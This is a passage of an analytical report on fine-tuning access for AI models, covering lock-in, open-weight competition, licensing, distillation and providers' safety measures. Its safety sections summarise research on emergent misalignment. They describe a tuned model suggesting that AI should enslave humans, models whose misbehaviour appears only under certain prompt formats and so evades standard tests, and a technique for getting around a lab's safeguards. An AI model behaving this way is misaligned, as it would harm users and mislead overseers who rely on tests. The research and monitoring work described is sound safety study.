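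The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, will own the medical model it is developing with Microsoft. But a customer can legally own a model and still depend on the only company allowed to host it, or on the software that makes it useful. The Context's *Frontier Tuning Turns Enterprise Tuning Paths Into Microsoft Platform Assets* (2026) argues that the hardest things to move are often the tests, feedback systems, permissions and staff habits built up around a model. The piece is commentary and has no data on actual moves, but its argument is plausible for Frontier Tuning, since most of what the service produces is designed to work together inside Microsoft's system.

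Suppose the insurer used Frontier Tuning for two years and then wanted to leave. It could take its 5,000 original claims, its policy documents and any grader it had written itself, but it would have to rebuild the practice environment, the access rules and the connections to its claims software. The largest loss might be the records of the steps the agent took on each claim and how they turned out. Microsoft calls such records the most valuable data, and they accumulate on its platform. Microsoft promises that the customer's knowledge remains the customer's own, but the Frontier Tuning announcement describes no way to move the finished system to another cloud.

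Microsoft's customers therefore have more freedom to change a model than OpenAI's do, and sometimes more time to use the result, but they depend more heavily on their cloud supplier. How much this matters depends on what they would have done otherwise. A company that already keeps its documents, email and software at Microsoft becomes only slightly more dependent, while one that had planned to train an open-weight model and run it wherever computing was cheapest gives up much more independence. The second company can limit that loss by keeping its examples, graders and records of agents' work outside the platform, in a form that another training service can use.

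## Do open-weight models force closed providers to loosen access?

A company that keeps its examples and graders outside any one platform can use them to train an open-weight model if a closed provider refuses fine-tuning. If the open-weight model is good enough, the company leaves, and the provider loses the inference income as well as the training fee. By this argument, refusal costs closed providers more as open-weight models improve, until they have to allow fine-tuning.

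As open-weight models improve, the pressure on closed providers to offer tuning can rise and later fall, because some customers would leave even if tuning were offered. Suppose 100 of a provider's customers want a tuned model. While open-weight models are poor, 10 would leave if the provider refused and none if it agreed, so refusing loses it 10 customers. With better open-weight models, 40 would leave after a refusal and 5 would leave regardless, so refusing loses it 35. Once open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, 80 would leave after a refusal, but 60 would leave regardless because they want weights they can keep, so refusing loses it only 20. A provider can also reduce the pressure by improving its standard model.

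### How large is the quality gap?

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026. The announcement, Amazon (2026), compares eight open-weight models with five closed ones. Some of its results, with the best score on each side:

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
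| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 90.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own programming test) | Ergo, 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

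Open-weight models roughly match closed ones on the first three tests and fall far behind on the last two. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests, while Amazon says it kept the data for its own tests out of Ergo's training. Amazon also chose the competitors, and KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that Amazon left out DeepSeek.

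Customers who want fine-tuning mostly need it for tasks where open-weight models perform nearly as well as closed ones. Gradient Flow lists classification, extraction, forecasting, choosing tools and running repeatable workflows as typical company uses. An insurer that sorts claims into twelve queues gains little from a model that can work alone for days. In early 2026, the only tuned closed models that tuned open-weight models had to compete with were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1.

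### How much cheaper are open-weight models?

Thinking Machines Lab charges $1.50 per million tokens to train its open-weight model Inkling 2 Small, then $0.30 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens to run it. At those prices, the insurer would pay about $9 to train the model on its 5,000 old claims and $26 a year to sort new ones. A tuned GPT-4.1 would cost about $150 to train and $264 a year to run for the same work. Open weights would save the insurer less than $400 in the first year, which is very little compared with the value of better sorting.

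A cheaper model can even cost more when its failures need a person's attention. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) relays Amazon's figure that Ergo costs $1.41 per task on AI SWE, a tenth as much as Opus 5.5. Ergo fails 34.6% of the tasks and Opus 14.7%. If an engineer has to fix each failure at a cost of C dollars, the two models cost the same when

1.41 + 0.346C = 14.10 + 0.147C

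which gives C ≈ 64. Above $64 per failure, perhaps an hour of an engineer's time, the closed model is the cheaper choice. A customer can shift this balance by tuning Ergo on its own tasks, but it has to do that work before it sees any saving.

The best open-weight models are also not especially cheap. Moonshot charges about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than OpenAI's standard price for GPT-4.1. Tencent Technology's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成* found that the hosting companies Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean only slightly less, even though anyone may host an open-weight model and competition should push its price towards its running cost. The outlet found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price.

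Scarce chips could explain much of this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so hosts need a lot of hardware to run it. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies serve customers whom Moonshot couldn't. Among other Chinese developers, DeepSeek raised its peak-hour price for V4-Pro by 350%, and Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and still saw use grow by 400%, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (Zhou, 2026). Open weights save customers the developer's profit margin, but running the model still requires paying for chips.

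### How much use goes to open-weight models?

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. They combined its usage and price records with test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena. Closed models handled 80% of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones, and took over 95% of spending. They scored only about 10% higher on the main tests, and open models caught up with each new closed model within three to six months.

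The researchers then looked for cases where users had picked a closed model although an open one scored higher and cost less. Switching all of that use to the better open model would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the platform's revenue. Across the whole market, they estimated missed savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year, based on three estimates of market size, and preferred a figure of $24.8 billion.

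The large figure is uncertain because OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the market and its users may choose differently from everyone else. The calculation also considers only price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or distrust of foreign models may explain the choices, but they could not tell which mattered most.

The study has a more serious gap on fine-tuning because it excludes tuned models, whether customers retrained all the weights or used adapters, and models that companies run on their own machines. If a customer responded to a refusal by training Qwen and running the result itself, that usage would not appear in the data. Cursor's and Thomson Reuters' own models show that some large customers train open-weight models, but nobody has counted how many do.

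In December 2025, the investor Tunguz (2025) reported that open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter had stayed at around 22% to 25% over the previous year, apart from a brief rise to 35%, and concluded that closed providers still had pricing power. By June 2026, Tunguz put the share at 69.1%. This figure is a snapshot, and use tends to jump when developers try a newly released model. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most companies can. Still, the share nearly tripled in about six months, which is too large a change to dismiss.

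Token counts also overstate how much spending has shifted to open models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, as they did in Nagle and Yue's data, they would account for about 73% of spending on this platform with 30.9% of the tokens. The price ratio has probably changed since 2025, though.

### Who trains open-weight models for customers?

Thinking Machines Lab launched its training service, Tinker, in October 2025, betting that more companies would tune models once a service made it easy enough. Tinker splits the work between the customer and the host. For example, when an insurer uses reinforcement fine-tuning, Tinker runs the model and updates the adapter, while the insurer's own program scores the attempts. The insurer sends Tinker the claims but doesn't have to share the rules it uses to judge answers.

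This division lets Tinker serve a law firm and a chip designer with the same four functions, but each customer needs someone who can write the training program. Tinker's first users were AI researchers who could already do this and mainly wanted to avoid managing chips. Thinking Machines Lab first offered 14 text-only models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and has since added more than 20, including Kimi, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

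Thinking Machines Lab also trains its own models, the Inkling family, the first of which appeared in July 2026. Zhidongxi's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI* (2026) describes the November release, Inkling 2 Small, as having 594 billion weights and using 17 billion for each token. It scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 13 for its predecessor. The lab designed it to respond well to tuning. In a test on investment analysis, with the same data and method, it needed 75 training steps to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200. Customers can download the versions they train and run them elsewhere.

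In another demonstration, Inkling 2 Small handled the tuning of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, to forecast things like the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data and found a mistake in its own setup. It tried reinforcement learning, but the forecasts became overconfident, so it went back to training on examples. The job took just over four hours and cost $426, and the tuned model's errors on new data were about 15% smaller. This is a single case, reported by the company that sells the service. But if models can do this work reliably, the insurer would no longer need scarce specialists, and the substitution argument would apply to many more customers.

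Together AI sells two kinds of model-tuning service. In the first, a customer hands over its data for a managed job that trains on example answers or on pairs of better and worse ones. *Together Post-Training* describes the second, similar to Tinker's, in which the customer writes its own training program and Together runs the machines. The models available for tuning include ones from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, as well as Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Fireworks, whose main business is running open-weight models for other companies, also hosts Microsoft's MAI models for developers to tune. Gradient Flow counts more than 25 start-ups working on reinforcement fine-tuning, many of them selling practice environments, graders or data tools. A customer refused by a closed provider can therefore turn to many other services, although their quality surely varies.

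### Licences between free and closed

Developers of open-weight models increasingly let customers change the weights but want a share when another company sells hosting for them. Ergo's licence, for example, lets anyone run, tune, redistribute or sell the model without a fee, subject to Amazon's rules on acceptable use. But a company that sells access to Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. An insurer of any size can tune Ergo for its own claims department without that agreement.

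Moonshot has the same threshold for Kimi K3. Zhou explains that whether it applies depends on a company's size and type of business, not on how much the company earns from Kimi. A start-up with $19 million in revenue, all from hosting models, owes nothing, while a huge cloud company must negotiate before it starts selling Kimi. Alibaba put a similar condition on its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard free licence.

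According to China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had yet to agree on how to divide revenue or audit usage. The host's profit would depend on whether Moonshot's share is taken before or after computing costs. Suppose a customer spends $100 and the host's computing costs are $70. If Moonshot takes 30% of the $100, the host makes no profit. If it takes 30% of the $30 left after computing costs, Moonshot gets $9 and the host keeps $21.

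If the share applies to all revenue, a host has to charge 43% more to cover its costs (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Moonshot's condition covers companies that sell fine-tuning as well as inference, so small customers could end up paying the share through training services. They can rarely avoid it by running a big model themselves. Even the smallest official version of Ergo needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or four of the newer GB300s. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, eight chips would cost the insurer about $210,000 a year, far more than it gains from tuning. Revenue sharing therefore makes closed models somewhat more competitive, especially for customers who depend on a host.

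Developers have a reasonable case for revenue sharing, since a company that earns nothing when others sell its model may not be able to afford to train the next one. But customers can choose from several good models without such terms. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash use the MIT licence, which requires no payment, and Inkling 2 Small uses Apache 2.0. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, banned commercial use of its M2.7 model, then replaced the ban with a $20 million threshold for M3. Lambert, who follows open models closely, thinks it is still unclear whether revenue sharing earns developers enough to sustain them (*Podcast #21*, 2026).

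Amazon probably has a different motive from Moonshot, because it earns money when customers run Ergo on Bedrock. Ergo's licence lets customers leave, unlike Microsoft's licensed weights, but it also stops Microsoft and Google from selling Ergo in their own clouds without Amazon's agreement.

### Concerns about Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and some buyers won't use them. Lambert says Amazon's chief executive described customers as worried about long-term dependence on China. In July 2026, reports that the US administration wanted to ban Chinese open-weight models gave companies another reason to hesitate. A company would keep any model it had already downloaded, but a ban could make using it illegal or cut off updates.

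American buyers who ruled out Chinese models used to be left with much weaker substitutes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 63.3, while Inkling 2 Small, the best American open-weight model until December, scores 12.9. Ergo, the American model that overtook it, scores 46.2, which narrows the gap from 50 points to 17. If concerns about Chinese models have been protecting closed providers, they now do so less, at least for programming.

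European customers have a further problem with Ergo. KIberblick notes that Amazon offers it in its European data centres only through global routing, so Amazon may process requests anywhere in the world. A European insurer with medical reports in its files might have to rent its own machines or choose a different model.

### Distillation

Developers can narrow the gap with closed models by training on their outputs. In the simplest form of distillation, which doesn't require access to the strong model's weights, they send the model many questions, collect its answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning.

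American and Chinese officials disagree about how much distillation matters and whether it is wrong. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

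Distillation is standard, and American companies use it too. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small partly on outputs from Kimi K3, which it filtered for correctness. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models, while Ergo's licence has no such rule, so the dispute is partly about breaking terms of service. The American account also can't fully explain the scores, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on DeepSWE than every closed model in Amazon's comparison, and a model that only copied would be unlikely to pull ahead.

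If American officials are right, closed labs are helping to create the substitutes that threaten them, so they have good reason to watch who uses their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that distillation could bring China within months of American capabilities, according to BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements on countering distillation in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI also obtained stronger protections for its outputs when it agreed to keep supplying Cursor.

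The risk of distillation is a weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning in particular. A copier can collect answers from the standard model, so ending fine-tuning would not block the main method of copying. Fine-tuning might help a copier a little, for instance by training the model to explain its work more fully, but a lab could deal with that by approving customers individually. Labs worried about distillation are more likely to respond with identity checks, usage limits and contract terms.

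### Why did OpenAI close fine-tuning anyway?

OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026, between Tunguz's two counts, while open-weight models were improving and gaining users quickly. Anthropic faced the same competition and let its only tunable model lapse. If open-weight models generally forced closed providers to loosen access, both companies should have expanded fine-tuning.

One possible explanation is that the pressure was still weak. Nagle and Yue found users staying with closed models that were worse and more expensive, and most companies don't fine-tune. At the end of 2025, a provider could reasonably expect few customers to leave over fine-tuning. The June figures make that expectation less reasonable, at least for developers who can switch easily.

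Closed providers might instead respond by cutting prices. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo as part of a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI, and Microsoft has priced its MAI models well below OpenAI's. But OpenAI did not try to save its fine-tuning service by cutting prices. In November 2026, training GPT-4.1 still cost nearly 17 times as much as training Inkling 2 Small. Price competition may be affecting OpenAI's standard models, which could reduce demand for tuning, but it hardly affected tuning itself.

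It seems more likely that OpenAI has given up this part of the market. Its newest models have their largest advantage on long, difficult tasks, where customers will pay a high price and open-weight models are poor substitutes. Sorting claims earns it little and takes up chips it could use for those tasks. Interconnects describes open and closed models as separate economies growing at different rates, with closed labs earning their money from the most valuable knowledge work. Customers can also tune gpt-oss through other companies without OpenAI having to maintain the result. OpenAI signed the July open letter in support of open-weight models, but this is weak evidence, since companies sign letters for political reasons and an OpenAI executive, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape".

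Google's choices suggest that open-weight models put some pressure on closed providers to offer tuning. The Flash models it lets customers tune are the kind that compete most directly with open-weight models on routine tasks. Google also has a large cloud business, so it loses more than OpenAI does when a customer moves its tuning elsewhere. Competition from open-weight models can therefore lead one provider to offer tuning and another to stop, depending on what else customers buy from them.

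Giving up narrow tasks could be expensive for OpenAI later. Gradient Flow argues that the labs' best customers will keep using their own data and feedback to build better models, until they compete with the labs. A company that has learned to train a model to sort claims can use the same people and tools to train one to settle them. How quickly this happens depends largely on whether open-weight models catch up on long tasks. On Amazon's test of such tasks, the best open-weight models still score less than a third as high as Fable 5.2.

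## How do safety risks limit the customization on offer?

Closed models have their largest lead on long, difficult tasks, some of which are dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. A provider therefore takes a bigger risk by letting customers fine-tune its newest model than an older one that sorts claims well enough. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and harmful data can pass a provider's screening. Providers also have to plan for customers who mean no harm but end up with a model that behaves badly.

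### Why a tuned model needs new tests

Some safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, run outside the model and work the same way whichever weights produced the answer. Refusals come from the model's weights, so fine-tuning can change them.

When the insurer trains on its 5,000 old claims, the loss measures only how probable the model makes the handlers' answers. It doesn't measure whether the model refuses to help with a crime, and the old claims contain no requests for such help. Training changes any weight whose adjustment makes the right queue more probable, including weights that also contribute to refusals. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while the model gets worse at refusing, and the insurer's accuracy figures won't show this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that this can happen even when the training data contains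 nothing harmful, and that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are using a less safe model.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the answers had security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

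Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes showed no such spread. The spread therefore seemed to depend on the answers looking like the work of someone willing to harm the user, and not on the flawed code alone.

Researchers at OpenAI then tested whether the effect was limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong ones or subtly wrong ones. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misbehaviour, and correct ones did not. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which matters because errors in a company's records are more likely to be subtle. Reinforcement fine-tuning had the same effect on a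 reasoning model when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a badly written grader could cause the problem even if the customer's data is sound.

Wang and colleagues think the misbehaviour comes from reckless or malicious characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Training on bad car advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, which can include a tendency to act like one of these characters, who have other bad habits too. The researchers compared 2.1 million patterns of activity inside GPT-4o before and after training and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important was usually active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misbehaving models give fewer.

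In the OpenAI experiments, mild misbehaviour appeared when a quarter of the health answers in the training data were wrong, or when three-quarters of the code examples were bad. If the insurer's handlers had sent 8% of old claims to the wrong queue, that error rate would be well below both levels, though Wang and colleagues warn that smaller amounts of bad data can also do harm. The damage also seemed easy to repair, since fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour in their tests.

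Later work makes that repair look less reliable. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when the researchers told it to write its answers inside Python code. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples also passed the standard test but still misbehaved when the request resembled the insecure code. Similarly, an insurer that trains a model on records containing dishonest treatment of one kind of claim might get a model that behaves well except on that kind of claim.

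### How common is the problem?

Some base models are much more susceptible than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using questions from outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

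shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so a model that went from misbehaving 10% of the time to 55% would score 0.5. These are the average results for five of the models, with the changes in general ability and in the share of coherent answers in percentage points.

| Base model | Shift towards bad behaviour | General ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
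| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Model size made no clear difference, but the two newest models were the least affected. This may not mean that newer models are safer to tune. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters reached less of it than of the other models, which could explain its score. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance differences between runs could have affected the scores.

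Several studies suggest that the original finding, though real, overstated how easily this happens by accident. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The apparent quick repair largely disappeared once they accounted for differences in answer length. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a model on harmless aesthetic preferences and still judged 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) misaligned, similar to the 4% other researchers found after training on insecure code. Some of what looks like learned malice may therefore be a general weakening of the model's safeguards. The two problems would need different remedies, though the distinction hardly matters to an insurer's customers.

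Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. A company that trains on its ordinary records, such as an insurer using its claims handlers' real decisions, is therefore probably at less risk than one that asks another model to invent examples. But inventing examples is common practice, and OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends collecting a larger model's answers to train a smaller one.

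### Usage terms and identity checks

Providers' cheapest defence is a contract that forbids certain uses. Amazon attaches rules on acceptable use even to Ergo, which customers can download and change. A provider writes such terms once and can cite them to close an account, but they stop only people who obey them or fear the consequences. Broadly worded terms can also obstruct honest work. A ban on writing attack software, for example, could apply to a security firm that a bank has hired to test its defences.

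A provider can check who a customer is before granting access. Microsoft requires approval for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. Anthropic has used account age to make distillation harder. Since 1 September 2026, new accounts have been unable to edit Claude's earlier replies while keeping the record of its reasoning, but existing accounts can still do so with current models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

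Checking customers individually takes staff time, so it favours large buyers. If vetting a company costs $1,000 and the provider keeps 40% of revenue as profit, the company has to spend $2,500 before the provider breaks even. That is about ten years of the insurer's bills for a tuned GPT-4.1. New firms and foreign ones may also find it harder to prove they are legitimate, even if they can pay.

Thinking Machines Lab says Tinker's core requirement is that customers can start a run of any size at any time, which leaves little room for case-by-case approval. The security features it has added, such as single sign-on, role-based permissions and an audit log, mainly help customers protect their own data and models. They could also help investigators after an incident, since they record which employee did what.

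### Screening the training data

Microsoft scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before a fine-tuning job starts, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. If it finds too much, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the problem and doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have arranged different filter settings for ordinary use.

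A scan for these categories causes the most trouble for people whose work involves unpleasant material. A company that trains a model to recognize threats and explicit comments, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Haiku, needs a file full of them. Hospitals have notes about self-harm, and the insurer has descriptions of violent injuries. A scan for violence and hate also won't detect that a tenth of a garage's repair advice is wrong.

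If few customers mean harm, most of the customers that even an accurate screen refuses will be honest. Suppose 10,000 customers each send a provider a file, and ten of them mean harm. A screen that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly refuses 2% of the others would stop nine harmful customers and about 200 honest ones, so about 96% of those refused would be honest. If it wrongly refused only 0.2%, it would still turn away about 20 honest customers along with the nine who mean harm.

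Complaints on OpenAI's forum fit this pattern, though a provider can't easily tell from a complaint whether the customer is honest. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer checked a dataset with OpenAI's free moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still refused to train on it. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer received no explanation of what made a file unsafe. A third objected that OpenAI could block a dataset it had accepted a month earlier. OpenAI has a reason to keep its explanations vague, since precise ones would help people evade the screen, but vague explanations leave honest customers guessing which examples to remove.

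Screening is harder on a service like Tinker, where the customer's program directs the training and can keep its scoring rules private. The host may have no complete file to inspect beforehand, so it would have to judge the training from the model's attempts and the scores the program returns.

### Testing the finished model

Microsoft also tests the tuned model after training. An automated system holds simulated conversations with it and measures how often the model produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model, and Microsoft bears the computing cost of the training run. OpenAI also doesn't charge customers for its half hour of safety testing.

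The computing for such a test is fairly cheap. If a tuned model gives a harmful answer to a fraction q of questions, a test with n questions will catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model fails on one in 1,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of revealing the problem, and a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. With 100 tokens per question and 300 per answer, those 3,000 questions would cost about $12 at the price of a tuned GPT-4.1, plus the cost of grading. The provider spends more on handling disputed results and updating the test.

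Adding questions to a safety test won't help if they are the wrong ones. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data looked safe until they asked for answers in code. Domingues and colleagues found a similar problem with the eight questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment. Averaged across their eight models, training on insecure code led to no misaligned answers to those questions but clearly increased discrimination on the larger test. A good test for the insurer's model would therefore include realistic claims as well as general questions. The insurer is better placed than the provider to write the claims.

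A provider can also check a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues saw an internal pattern linked to malicious characters become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on their ordinary test of misbehaviour. A provider of closed models could run this check on every tuned version, but a customer without access to the weights could not. So far, the method has mostly detected a kind of damage that researchers already knew how to find.

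Errors in safety tests can disrupt honest customers' plans. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier training job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests although the earlier one had passed. A reply said OpenAI had issued a fix and new jobs should work. A delay of a few days would only annoy most companies, but it could matter a lot to one that has to replace a tuned model before its base model shuts down.

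### Monitoring the model in use

Some problems appear only after release, so providers watch how customers use their models. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour among the company's safeguards. Microsoft screens requests and answers in real time for certain models it hosts from other developers, if content filtering is switched on. It doesn't share those requests with the model's developer, so the developer can't use them to spot misuse.

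Fine-tuning doesn't weaken monitoring as long as the model stays on the provider's machines. Once a customer downloads its weights from Tinker, the provider can no longer monitor how the model is used. Microsoft's licensed weights have to stay in Azure, which gives Microsoft a chance to notice and stop misuse.

The main objection to monitoring is privacy. To investigate a suspicious request, someone may need to read it, and a hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in phases in autumn 2026. The monitoring data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This should make monitoring acceptable to more companies, though it relies on the customer to investigate its own employees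 honestly.

### Lighter safeguards for approved customers

A provider can give trusted customers different behaviour without offering fine-tuning, by changing the filters around the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has lighter safeguards and is available by application to organizations doing defensive security or biomedical work. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so Anthropic doesn't charge extra for the lighter safeguards.

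The previous version gives some idea of how much the restrictions lower performance for ordinary customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's safeguards intervened on a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the work. A customer who does no cybersecurity work might never notice, but a security firm would keep getting the weaker model for the jobs it cares about most.

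This arrangement spares the provider most of the problems of fine-tuning. The provider tests one set of weights, serves all its customers from the same machines, and can withdraw a customer's permission immediately or correct a filter for everyone at once. In September 2026, Anthropic began letting all Fable users search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop attacks that exploit them. It expected the change to make its cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. It had also made its biology safeguards 85% less likely to interrupt harmless questions about basic biology and medicine.

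OpenAI has given its restricted cyber models separate names. In November, it announced that one of them, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, would shut down on 1 February 2027. As a replacement, it recommended "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that customers have different levels of access. Both companies therefore seem to base access on who the customer is, but Anthropic makes it clearer that the underlying model is the same.

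Even approved customers don't get the benefits of fine-tuning. A drug company with access to Mythos can ask questions that Fable would pass to another model, but Mythos hasn't been trained on the company's own experiments, so the company has to supply that knowledge through instructions and retrieval.

### Has rivalry widened access?

Anthropic has broadened access to Mythos quickly. In June 2026 it offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September it had enrolled its first life scientists, though only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. In November it said it had recently expanded both verification programmes.

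Competition may have encouraged this, since OpenAI and Google also have cyber models, and a security firm that one lab turns away can apply to another. But Anthropic has not linked wider eligibility to a rival's offer in any of its announcements. The evidence for customer pressure is stronger. Anthropic presented the September changes to price, data retention and safeguards as a response to customer feedback, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that addressing such concerns could become the new pattern for releases. More accurate filters also let a lab loosen restrictions without adding as much risk.

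In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. The refusal gave its rival OpenAI an opportunity, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department soon afterwards. The dispute concerned terms of use rather than fine-tuning, but a buyer that large could put similar pressure on a lab over other kinds of access.

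Four months later, the US government intervened because Anthropic's safeguards seemed too weak. It imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of their release because of a technique for getting around the safeguards. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House restored access after a cyber review. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A lab that has lost sales of its best model over one weakness has a strong reason not to let thousands of customers create their own versions of it. Anthropic is also coordinating with the US government to expand Mythos to more domestic and foreign organizations, so competition alone can't determine who gets access.

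### What if refused customers go elsewhere?

A customer who can't tune a closed model can often tune an open-weight one. If everyone who wanted to do harm switched, restricting tuning would lose the provider honest customers without preventing any harm.

To see how much refusal achieves, suppose that a refused person turns to an open-weight model with probability s and then causes a fraction k of the harm that they would have caused with the closed one. Refusal prevents

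1 − s·k

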